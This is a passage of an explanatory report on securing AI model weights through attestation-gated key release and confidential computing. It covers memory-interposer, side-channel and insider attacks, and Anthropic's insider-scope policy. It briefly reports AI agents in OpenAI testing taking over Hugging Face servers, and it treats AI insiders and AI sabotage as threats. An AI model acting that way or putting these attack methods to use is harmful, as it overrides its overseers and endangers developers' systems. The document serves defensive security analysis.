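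Two processes in the same guest share a kernel, and an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can get around the separation between them. Separate guests give stronger protection, and the gate helps in this case. The developer can give the parsing guest its own image and leave its measurement off the release policy for the weights. An attacker who takes over that guest cannot get the key by presenting its attestation, because the service rejects that measurement.

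The guest with the weights still has to accept data from the parsing guest, and the risk depends on how simple that data is. Text can arrive as token numbers, which are easy to check because they are whole numbers in a known range. Images and video usually arrive as large arrays of numbers, similar to the prompt embeddings that exposed vLLM to attack in 2025. A separate parsing guest adds some delay and uses more memory, and it helps less for a text-only service, which has fewer complicated formats to parse.

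### Erasing the key and restarting the guest

After loading the weights, the guest no longer needs the data key and can erase it. Otherwise, an intruder could send the 32-byte key out in a single message and use it to decrypt ciphertext stolen from storage. Without the key, the intruder has to move 1 TB of weights out of the guest, which takes longer and is easier to notice. The guest has to erase every copy of the key, including any that software libraries have left in memory. Erasure comes too late if the attacker's code runs while the model is loading, as it could with the vLLM flaw that CERT.hr describes.

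An intruder in the guest may also be able to request the key again, because the guest still has an approved measurement and a new attestation passes the check. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-release service offline and connecting it only when a guest needs to decrypt weights. In the example, the developer could disconnect the service once all 50 servers were running, so the outsider on day ten could not request the key. But a server that crashed at night could not load its model until someone reconnected the service.

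Regular restarts remove malicious code that exists only in memory, because the guest starts again from its approved image. If storage delivers the encrypted weights at 5 GB per second, loading 1 TB takes 200 seconds, so a daily restart would take up only about 0.2% of each server's time. But 50 daily restarts require 50 key releases a day, which is hard to combine with a key-release service that is mostly offline. The developer could restart all servers within a short nightly window, but this would reduce capacity during that time.

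A restart does not fix the bug that let the attacker in. The attacker can send the same malformed image minutes later and, because the weights have not changed, resume copying where the restart interrupted it. Restarts are therefore most useful against attackers who cannot easily repeat their break-in, for instance because they used a stolen credential that has since expired.

A weekly restart may also come too late if an attacker needs only a weekend. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ran code on 41 dataset-processing servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and gained full control of at least one machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and says the intruder moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

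### Renewed attestation

A developer can require every guest to present a new attestation regularly, for example every hour, before it receives more keys or customer requests. This can reveal an accelerator in an unapproved state, outdated firmware or a guest still running a withdrawn image, but it does not reveal an intruder in the memory of an approved guest.

The check must also reject old attestations. In their audit of Meta's Private Processing, Hess and colleagues rated the lack of this guarantee as high severity. Trail of Bits found that the phones did not send a nonce, so an attacker who had once stolen a guest's session keys could have kept using them with its old attestation as a permanent backdoor. A nonce forces the attacker to stay in control of a running guest or break into one again. The same applies to a key-release service that accepts renewed attestations.

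Renewed attestation is most useful once the developer has learned of a flaw. Suppose that on day twelve the developer discovers the bug that the outsider used on day ten and removes the image's measurement from the release policy. Every server still running that image then fails its next check and receives no further keys. If the developer introduces a new model that week, the compromised guest cannot decrypt it.

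The old model's weights are still readable in the memory of those servers. The developer could design the guest to delete them whenever a check fails, but software in the guest would have to do the deleting, and an intruder with full privileges could stop it. Shutting the guest down from the host is more reliable, because the intruder does not control the host. The developer therefore depends on the operator to act quickly, although the gate was supposed to make trusting the operator unnecessary.

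The gate has no effect on a copy of the decrypted weights that the attacker has already made. The developer can't revoke that copy the way an owner can change a stolen password, because running the weights requires no one's permission. Encrypting the model again under a new data key protects only the developer's own stored files. The developer can train a new model and release its key only to a repaired image, but the attacker can still run the old model.

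## Can someone outside the guest read the weights through side channels or physical access?

Someone outside the guest can read the weights on some hardware, but the published attacks have mostly yielded keys or users' data, not the weights of a large model. Such an outsider cannot log in to the guest but may control the host's software, have physical access to the server, or rent another accelerator in it.

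Someone outside the guest could try to steal the 1 TB of weights or the 32-byte data key that decrypts them. They could also steal a key that a processor uses to sign attestations, then pass off an unprotected machine as an approved guest. A leak too slow to copy the weights may still reveal a key in seconds.

### What memory encryption leaves out

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate guests, while Intel's older SGX isolates single programs. All three encrypt the server's main memory, which consists of removable modules on the motherboard.

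This encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value recurs. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads is current, so if an attacker puts an old ciphertext back, it decrypts without an error. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes both weaknesses to the move from PCs to servers, when Intel gave up some safeguards to raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB.

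Attackers can exploit both weaknesses with an interposer. In 2025, researchers presented two interposers for DDR4, the older generation of memory modules. WireTap costs about $1,000 and Battering RAM under $50, according to Keysight (2025). With Battering RAM, researchers copied ciphertext from a protected program into one they controlled to obtain the plaintext. On AMD processors, they also made a manipulated guest pass attestation. According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4 memory that rely on SGX or SEV-SNP. Two later attacks, TEE.fail and DDRop, target DDR5, which current cloud servers use. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists every part of the attack device with its price.

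| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Fall 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Cost of parts | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Records traffic | Discards writes |
| Affected technologies | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Plaintext of protected data, false attestation on AMD | Signing key for Intel attestations, other private keys | Plaintext of a guest's memory, false attestation on Intel TDX |

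### TEE.fail

Earlier work had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000. In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues intercepted it with secondhand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

The researchers recorded memory traffic while Intel's software on the server was signing with the key that certifies the machine. The software looks up intermediate values in a table, and the key determines which entries it reads. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, the researchers could recognize the entries by their ciphertext and work out the key from a single signature. The server had all of Intel's updates and counted as fully trustworthy.

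Anyone with this key can use an unprotected computer to sign a TDX attestation with any measurement. The researchers did this with two applications, one of them an interface for a language model. They could also present an attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator in another computer as their own.

Individual guests can lose their secrets too. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, a feature called Ciphertext Hiding prevents the host's software from reading a guest's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory connection from doing so. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from a guest on such a processor. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose participants share one master key inside SGX. They extracted one participant's private key and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. The 50 servers in the example are set up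 similarly, since each guest uses its own private key to obtain the same data key. An attacker who extracted one guest's private key and had recorded its exchange with the key-release service could recover the data key.

TEE.fail is much less suited to copying weights. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext for low-entropy data (data with few possible values), but a block of weights has too many possible values for this. Memory is encrypted in 16-byte blocks, each holding 16 weights in the example. Even if each weight could take only 16 values, a block would have about 1.8×10<sup>19</sup> possible contents, and the attacker would need a separate dictionary for each address. The interposer also covers just one memory channel, while a server with TDX has at least 16. Most importantly, the weights pass through main memory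 only while the model is loading, unless the software keeps a copy there.

### DDRop

DDRop lets an attacker change what a protected machine reads from memory. It uses an interposer, a small board of electronic switches that runs at the memory's full speed. The interposer makes a memory module reject a write and suppresses the error message, so the processor continues with old data as if it were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active interposer attack on DDR5. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labor and development.

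The attacker needs control of the host's software and one short visit to the server to install the board. The rest of the attack happens in software, so someone other than the installer can carry it out. The attack does not require a bug in the guest.

On TDX, the researchers discarded writes that Intel's trusted firmware makes when it sets up the tables assigning memory to guests. A guest under their control could then access any address in the server's memory. What they could do with this access depended on how TDX protected the memory's integrity. In the default mode, called logical integrity, they obtained two results that directly threaten the secrets of other guests:

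- **Reading and altering protected memory.** The attacker's guest could reach the memory of other guests and the data structures that control them.
- **Switching on debug mode.** TDX normally prevents the host from inspecting a guest, but a setting allows it for software development. The attacker can only scramble this setting, because it is encrypted with a key the attacker does not have. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debug mode on, so five attempts succeed with a probability of 97%. The host can then copy the guest's memory in plaintext and restore the setting. The guest keeps running, and its attestation does not change.

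TDX also offers an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, which adds a cryptographic check to data in memory. This mode blocks both results because it detects tampering with data encrypted under another guest's key. It does not prevent the third result, which the researchers achieved in both modes. The attacker starts their own guest with any software they like and overwrites its launch measurement with that of an approved image. The processor then signs the false measurement, and the gate would release the data key to this guest if the rest of the evidence also met its policy.

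Of the physical attacks, DDRop's debug mode comes closest to taking the weights in bulk. If the attacker copies the guest's memory while the model is loading, the copy contains whatever part of the weights is there, and probably the data key. A later copy may contain neither if the guest has erased both. But the guest still has full control of its accelerators, and debug mode also lets the host write to the guest's memory. An attacker could in principle use this to take over the guest's software and have it copy the weights back from the accelerators. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the guest also undermines the accelerator's protection. Neither of De Meulemeester and colleagues' two TDX case studies involves an accelerator, so recovering the weights from the accelerators this way remains an inference.

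Developers can reduce the exposure by choosing cryptographic integrity and by letting only the accelerator obtain the data key. The second measure keeps both the key and the plaintext weights out of the guest's memory.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a research project on AMD's processors, presents an attack on SEV-SNP that works entirely in software, without an interposer. When an AMD server starts, a separate security processor sets up a table that records which guest owns which part of the memory. A malicious host can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to a device it controls, so the setup appears to succeed while the real table remains uninitialized. The host can then read and change a guest's memory or forge its attestation.

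For the developer, this is worse than DDRop in that a host administrator can do it remotely and leaves no circuit board behind. It is better in that manufacturers can often use new firmware to correct flaws in how a chip starts, and a release policy can reject servers that still run the old version. Gu and colleagues list twelve studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX and say that these flaws require timely updates of firmware and microcode, the processor's built-in control software. By contrast, Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

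*StackWarp* (2026) shows how a host can get into a guest without reading its memory. Many processors can run two programs at once on the same core, a feature called simultaneous multithreading. A malicious host can manipulate a guest running on one half of a core by changing a setting on the other half. The researchers recovered a private key, got past a password check for remote login and gained full privileges in a guest. The attack also worked on fully patched Zen 5 processors. An image without remote login would rule out the password attack, but not the others. Switching off multithreading prevents the attack but reduces performance.

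### Keys and side channels

Side channels are slower and less direct than these attacks. The host cannot read the guest's memory, but the two share caches, the small, fast memories where a processor keeps recently used data. The host can find out which addresses the guest has just used by measuring how long certain operations take. If the addresses a program uses depend on a secret, the host can work out the secret from them.

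The standard test case is an old implementation of the AES cipher that looks up values in tables. *TDXploit* (2025) recovered a complete AES key from a TDX guest by observing 8,986 encryptions. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovered part of a key's first byte in 89 milliseconds, and its best methods succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

A guest that decrypts 1 TB of weights with AES applies the cipher about 62.5 billion times with the same key, which gives an attacker many observations. If the guest used the old table-based implementation, the data key would probably be easy to recover. The developer can avoid using it. OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library in which Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack, disables it by default, and current server processors have AES instructions that need no tables. The developer still has to check every library that handles the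 data key, including the one that unpacks it after the release.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) takes the same view and adds that guest software can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidelines. AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both manufacturers thus leave the defense to whoever writes the guest software, which is more reasonable for a short piece of encryption code than for a whole inference server optimized for speed.

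### What side channels have revealed about models

None of the side-channel attacks described here has recovered the weights of a frontier-size model. The most advanced attack on a language model in a TEE, TDXRay, recovers users' prompts. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into words and parts of words and looks each one up in memory. Hornetz and colleagues observed these lookups from the host and reconstructed the prompts with an average similarity to the originals of 91.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3. All three generations of Intel Xeon processors they tested were vulnerable. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights.

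Protecting the accelerator does not help here, because the tokenizer usually runs on the CPU. Hornetz and colleagues informed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies in November 2025. They built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for every prompt, and found the slowdown acceptable.

The same method does not work for weights, because during inference the accelerator multiplies its input by entire matrices and reads the weights in an order that does not depend on their values. Even a perfect record of the memory addresses it reads would show where the weights are and how large the matrices are, but not the weights' values. Some models activate only certain parts for each word, and a record could show which ones. Earlier side-channel attacks on neural networks more often revealed the architecture than the weights, and the architecture of a language model is largely standard.

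An attacker learns more from the ciphertext in memory. Deterministic encryption reveals when values recur, and in *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a second neural network to generate weights from that pattern. They did not need to know the victim model's architecture or have valid inputs. In more than 8,000 cases, the generated networks reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data.

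This is the strongest result on weights so far, but test accuracy only shows that the generated network can do the original's task, not that the weights are the same. The attack also requires observing the encrypted memory of a guest that runs the network on the processor. In the example, the computation runs in the accelerators, where neither the host nor an interposer on the memory modules can observe the data. AMD introduced Ciphertext Hiding to counter attacks that read ciphertext from the host, but TEE.fail showed that physical access can make it ineffective.

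A newer type of attack comes from another customer on the same server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers two customers who rent different accelerators in one machine. The attacker has no special privileges and repeatedly times reads of their own data from the server's main memory. These reads take slightly longer when the other accelerator transfers a lot of data. From the duration of the slowdown, the researchers estimated the length of a model's answers with a correlation of 0.99. For models that refuse requests with short answers, they could also tell whether the model had refused, with up to 95.5% accuracy.

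The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. About a third of the trials failed. The attack also didn't work on a common production setup with vLLM, which leaked too little because it transferred data in short bursts. The attack reveals nothing about the weights themselves.

An attacker who already has a program on the victim's accelerator can use the same effect to send hidden messages. Song and colleagues reached 20 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit data key in 13 seconds. At that rate, sending the example's 8×10<sup>12</sup> bits of weights would take more than 12,000 years. The developer in the example also assigns all eight accelerators in a server to one guest, so no other customer uses a neighboring accelerator. When customers share a server, placing them on separate memory controllers almost eliminates the signal.

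### The accelerator's own memory

During inference, the complete weights are in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations control access to this memory but do not encrypt its contents, because decryption would slow down every read. Anyone who gets around the access control, whether through a flaw in the accelerator's firmware or by probing the chips, therefore finds the weights in plaintext.

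An accelerator's memory is harder to probe than main memory. Main memory sits in slots, so an attacker can insert a $159 board in minutes. The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as its processor, under protective layers and with dense connections. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker would have to open the package and would very likely destroy the chip. A laboratory with the right equipment might succeed, and a state that wanted a particular model could afford to ruin a few accelerators. Gu and colleagues also mention electromagnetic and cache-based side channels on NVIDIA accelerators, but say that such attacks usually assume the attacker shares the accelerator with the victim.

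An attacker has easier routes without confidential computing. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed a neural network without loss by listening to the connection between processor and accelerator. They also cite an attack that copied the contents of HBM during idle periods on this connection while inference continued. Confidential computing counters both attacks, but Jain and colleagues report that most inference runs without it, partly because it increases latency by about 10% to 20%.

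CloakLM is their attempt to make a raw copy of HBM less useful. Inference software normally stores weights in large, continuous regions and reads them in a predictable order. A thief can therefore work out which bytes belong to which layer. CloakLM takes three measures:

1. It shapes the traffic between processor and accelerator to leave less spare capacity for copying.
2. It shuffles the placement of layers and of the weights within them.
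3. It scatters the pieces across physical memory.

The inference software has a map of the pieces and works as before. The system runs with vLLM and PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and needs no new hardware. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, Jain and colleagues measured performance close to that of an unmodified system.

Scattering leaves the weights unencrypted. If the pieces were 2 MB each, the 125 GB on one accelerator would consist of 62,500 pieces of readable weights, and a thief with a complete copy would lack only their order. CloakLM describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and does not claim to stop someone who can read the map or has taken over the host's operating system, virtualization software or firmware. It therefore cannot replace a TEE, which is supposed to withstand a hostile host. The two could complement each other, with the TEE keeping the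 map from the host and the scattering making a copy obtained through the accelerator's hardware harder to use. The combination adds little against an intruder in the guest, who can request the weights from the accelerator in the right order.

Encrypting HBM would be a stronger defense against probing. It would protect the accelerator's memory as memory encryption already protects the processor's, but with the same limits. The accelerator would decrypt the weights for any program in the guest, and deterministic encryption without a check for old data would have the weaknesses that interposers exploit.

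### Is physical attack out of scope?

Intel responded to TEE.fail that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both manufacturers had stated this limit before the attacks. But De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, who can open the server at any time.

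NVIDIA counted interposers among the attacks its design should withstand, but Intel and AMD exclude them from their threat models. NVIDIA's accelerators depend on a guest isolated by an Intel or AMD processor, so a developer who combines the two gets only the processor's weaker guarantee.

How much this matters depends on who owns the building.

**A developer who trusts the data center** can largely accept the manufacturers' position. The developer runs the 50 servers in its own facility or with a cloud provider that has guards, cameras and locked racks. An outsider would have to break in to reach the hardware, so the TEE mainly has to withstand software attacks. Mior and TDXRay matter more here than interposers because an intruder who takes over the host remotely can attempt them.

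Some physical risk remains even in a good data center. De Meulemeester and colleagues name technicians with rack access, memory modules tampered with during delivery, and authorities that force the operator to grant access. DDRop requires only one short visit, so the operator has to control every visit and inspect new hardware before using it.

Guards also protect only the servers in their own building. A thief can buy a server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its signing key at home and forge attestations with it. The developer's physical security does not prevent this attack unless the release policy also checks which processor the request comes from. Chuang and colleagues recommend either verifying that a server is in a secure location or accepting only individually listed processors, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

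A developer who places weights on a customer's premises cannot accept the risk of physical attack. NVIDIA's reference architecture is meant for this situation. The customer owns the servers, controls the host's software and has as much time as it wants. TEE.fail and DDRop require only these conditions. The customer also has the encrypted weights on its own disks, so it needs only the 32-byte data key to decrypt them. A list of approved processors does not help, because the customer's processors are on it.

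Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in existing systems. They attacked BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust server operators. An operator with an interposer could extract the service's secrets and profit from other participants' transactions without being noticed. BuilderNet handles transactions worth millions of dollars each month.

The parts cost very little compared with the value of the model weights. The remaining obstacles are the expertise required, which matters less now that De Meulemeester and colleagues are publishing the circuit designs and firmware, and the legal and commercial consequences of being caught. A hospital or bank that has signed a license has much to lose and probably little use for a stolen model, but a customer influenced by a hostile state may weigh the risks differently. Sealed server cases and unannounced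 inspections could make installing an interposer riskier, but an inspector who finds a broken seal cannot recover weights that have already been stolen.

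## What can an authorized insider still do?

An authorized insider can change who receives the key, approve software that leaks the weights, or copy weights that the developer has not yet encrypted. None of these requires a hardware flaw, because the insider uses rights that someone must have for the service to run. An outsider who takes over an insider's account gets the same rights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that an attacker could get them by deceiving an employee, compromising a workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider.

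### Who has power over the gate

| Insider | What they can do | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who works with plaintext weights | Copy the files | Access controls on the training systems |
| Editor of the release policy | Have the key released to a machine of their choice | Rules for changing the policy |
| Administrator of the key-release service | Alter the program that checks attestations | Rules for changing the service |
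| Administrator of the cloud account | Give themselves the right to edit the policy | Limits on the account, if there are any |
| Approver of images | Admit a malicious or outdated image | A second approver, if there is one |
| Developer of the serving software | Add code that leaks the weights | Code review |
| Host administrator | Copy ciphertext, try side-channel or physical attacks | The gate and the TEE |

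Attestation-gated key release works best against host administrators, who run the servers but don't control the key-release policy. Researchers can copy the weights most easily because they already work with unencrypted files. A developer of the serving software has the slowest route, because malicious code must pass review, enter an approved image and run on a server before it can copy anything.

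AI systems can hold some of these roles too. An agent with permission to change a company's infrastructure code may also be able to change the release policy. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI".

### Changing the policy instead of stealing the key

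Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that bypasses the TEE. An attacker takes over the administrator account that a developer uses to manage its systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. They use the account to find the encrypted weights in storage and identify which key in Amazon's key-management service protects them. The attacker then edits the key's policy to give themselves access and uses the service to decrypt the weights.

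In the trillion-parameter example, the attacker ends up with 1 TB of ciphertext and the 32-byte data key. The 50 servers keep running and their attestations stay valid, because the attack doesn't involve them. The edited policy need not require an attestation, so the attacker can decrypt the weights on any computer. If the attacker then restores the old policy, anyone who checks only the current settings won't see the change, and the attacker still has the data key.

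Attestation-gated key release requires a developer to trust everyone who is allowed to change the release policy, rather than everyone who can read a key file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the policy can technically decrypt the model, even if the policy is correct. So can anyone who can appoint a policy editor. These people are often cloud administrators, who keep systems running and may never need to handle weights.

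Keeping the key and the ciphertext in separate accounts makes the attack harder, because a policy editor then lacks the ciphertext and a storage administrator lacks the key. The separation fails if one person administers both accounts. It is also only a modest obstacle to a policy editor with a helper at the data center, because the hosts' disks hold the ciphertext too.

### Where the key-release service runs

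Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three homes for the service. Each excludes some insiders and leaves others.

| Home | Insiders it excludes | Insiders it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Employees without rights in the developer's cloud account | Administrators of that account, the provider's staff |
| A machine the developer owns | The provider's staff, administrators of the cloud account | Administrators of the machine |
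| A TEE | Administrators of the host, apart from physical attacks | People who build and approve the service's software and policy |

**The cloud provider's service** is the most convenient option, and some providers' services can already check attestations. But the provider has physical and network access to the service and could bypass the policy. Providers can restrict their own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the example of AWS's Nitro System, which Amazon designed to rule out operator access and which an outside company has reviewed. They also note that outsiders have difficulty verifying such restrictions.

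**Using the developer's own machine** removes the cloud administrator from the example above. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but that is true only of an attacker who enters through the cloud account. The developer's machine also has a policy, which its administrator can probably change. The developer must also secure the connection to the cloud, protect the keys and write the code that verifies attestations. A mistake in that code could let a malicious image pass.

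A TEE can generate the key itself and keep it from the host, so the host's administrator cannot simply read it. Control over the policy then moves from the cloud administrator to the people who approve the service's software. If the policy is part of the image, changing it changes the measurement, and the running service has to transfer its key to the new version, so whoever can authorize that transfer can change the policy.

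Some TEEs also have no permanent storage, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a service that runs continuously and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. If the service lost power, the 50 servers in the example would keep answering requests, but no server could load the model again until the developer recovered the key or encrypted the weights again. The developer therefore needs a backup of the key or of the plaintext weights, and some insider has to guard it.

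### Copies that never pass through the gate

Training software regularly saves checkpoints of a model's state so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If the developer in the example keeps the last 20 checkpoints, the training cluster's storage holds 20 TB of plaintext weights. The latest checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that insecure backups can defeat the protection of the running service.

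Destroying every plaintext copy after encryption would solve part of the problem, but developers may want to train the model further, and they would lose the model if they lost the key. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Many researchers could work without the weight files. RAND argues that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all its weights, so a developer can offer interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. A researcher would submit an experiment and receive the result. The model's architecture is harder to protect this way because it is small enough for an engineer to remember.

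Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists security projects the company was considering in February 2026. One was a pilot in which all work with models, including training and internal research, would use interfaces instead of raw weights. Another was a study of whether confidential computing could cover a model's entire research and development. In April, Anthropic chose two other projects: a small mock-up of a highly secured research environment and a method for proving which weights produced an output.

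Training in a TEE would keep the weights from the cluster's administrators, but not from the people who write the training code. Their program has to read and change every weight, and a malicious version could also copy the weights. Researchers change this code often, and every change to the measured software requires a new approval. They would also lose the debugging features that show why a training run has failed. Training in a TEE is therefore more practical for the final, stable steps than for daily research.

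### What insiders have taken

The public cases of leaked weights involve models that developers had shared with outsiders. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports on Meta and Mistral. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating online about a week later.

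In January 2024, an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of Mistral's early-access customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model, according to the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Mensch publicly suggested that the person who posted it credit Mistral, but the company could no longer recall the copy. A gate would probably have helped. If Mistral had delivered the model encrypted, for use only in an approved guest, the employee could have used it but would have had no readable file to post.

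The best-documented prosecution concerns secrets other than model weights. Tucker (2024), in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, reported the arrest of Linwei Ding, who had secretly worked with two companies based in China while employed at Google. A jury found Ding guilty on January 29, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, involving thousands of pages of confidential information.

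The material concerned AI chips and supercomputers, not weights, so a gate for weights would not have protected it. On September 1, 2026, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Almost two and a half years passed between arrest and sentence. Prosecution may deter an employee who wants to stay in the country, but it comes far too late to contain a copy of a current model.

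These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often insiders steal weights, because a company may keep a theft quiet or never notice it.

### Which insiders Anthropic defends against

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives preventing the theft of weights as one of their two aims. On May 14, eight days before activating the protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders they were meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

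The policy defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had permanent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Its commitment to robust controls covered only "basic" insiders, who had no such access and could not request it. Most people with direct power over key release would probably count as sophisticated.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. For chemical and biological weapons, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it considered a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards for everyone) a more likely cause than theft. It thought the few employees who could steal a model did not change the risk much. For models that speed up AI research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the AI itself. This reasoning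 is plausible for misuse by the general public, but weaker where a single thief can do great damage, such as a state that wants the newest model for its own research.

The policy as rewritten in February 2026 sets a higher standard, but only as a recommendation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for such models includes the monitoring described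 in its roadmap but does not guarantee that the company will meet this standard.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

The 2025 wording led to a public dispute. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those at its own cloud providers. If a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all host Claude, ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka objected mainly that Anthropic's practice differed from its promise, and did not call its choice reckless.

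Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all cloud environments, and later added that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access. Karnofsky doubted that the providers had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve such a theft and, given the capabilities of the time, worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups.

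Habryka replied that hardly anyone would read "insiders" to include another company's staff. If they were included, Habryka estimated, the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka had the better argument on the text, because the policy defined insiders by access to the systems that process weights, and many more people have that access than have permission to use the weights themselves. Karnofsky later acknowledged thinking in terms of authorized access to the weights and not knowing why the policy was worded differently.

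Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider attempting such a theft worthwhile within a year. The physical attacks published since October 2025 make the theft more technically credible, although none has extracted the weights of a large model. A cloud provider that attempted it would face enormous legal and commercial risks.

Anthropic is also building its own data centers. In October 2026, it added physical security at data centers to its goals for July 2027 and announced plans to run inference in isolated environments. In a data center it owns, Anthropic no longer has to guard against a cloud provider's staff, but it becomes responsible for the technicians with access to the racks.

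### Temporary access

An administrator with standing access can use it at any time. Developers can instead grant access on request and let it expire. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace permanent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carries the fewest permissions necessary (Anthropic, 2026). An employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval.

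Granting administrators access only when they need it helps most against stolen accounts. If an administrator needs to edit the release policy for two hours a month, the account has that power only about 0.3% of the time. A thief who takes over the account at a random moment will usually have to wait or make a suspicious request.

An insider with a legitimate task can wait for the next approved window. Changing a policy and obtaining a 32-byte key takes minutes at most. At 5 GB per second, the insider could read the full weights 18 times in a one-hour window. When the window closes, the insider loses authorization but keeps anything they have copied.

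### Approval by two people

Requiring a second person to approve every change to the release policy would have stopped the lone cloud administrator in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, provided the administrator could not switch off the requirement. Suppose ten people may edit the policy, and each has a 1% chance per year of becoming dishonest or losing control of their account. If one person can act alone, the chance that at least one of the ten poses a threat in a given year is about 9.6%. If every change needs two people, the chance that at least two of the ten pose a threat in the same year is about 0.4%.

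The calculation assumes that the ten risks are independent, but often they are not. Two colleagues can collude, and ten people form 45 possible pairs. An attacker who takes over the company's login system may control all ten accounts at once. The developer can reduce this danger by choosing two approvers from different departments and having them sign changes with separate hardware devices. A manager who can pressure both approvers is still a risk, so it matters that a rule also binds the chief executive.

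Approving requests out of habit can undo most of the benefit. If the second person approves nine out of ten requests without reading them, the risk in the calculation rises from 0.4% to almost 9%. People who see dozens of routine updates a week are likely to stop examining each one. The bootloader swap in Hess and colleagues' scenario at Meta relies on this habit.

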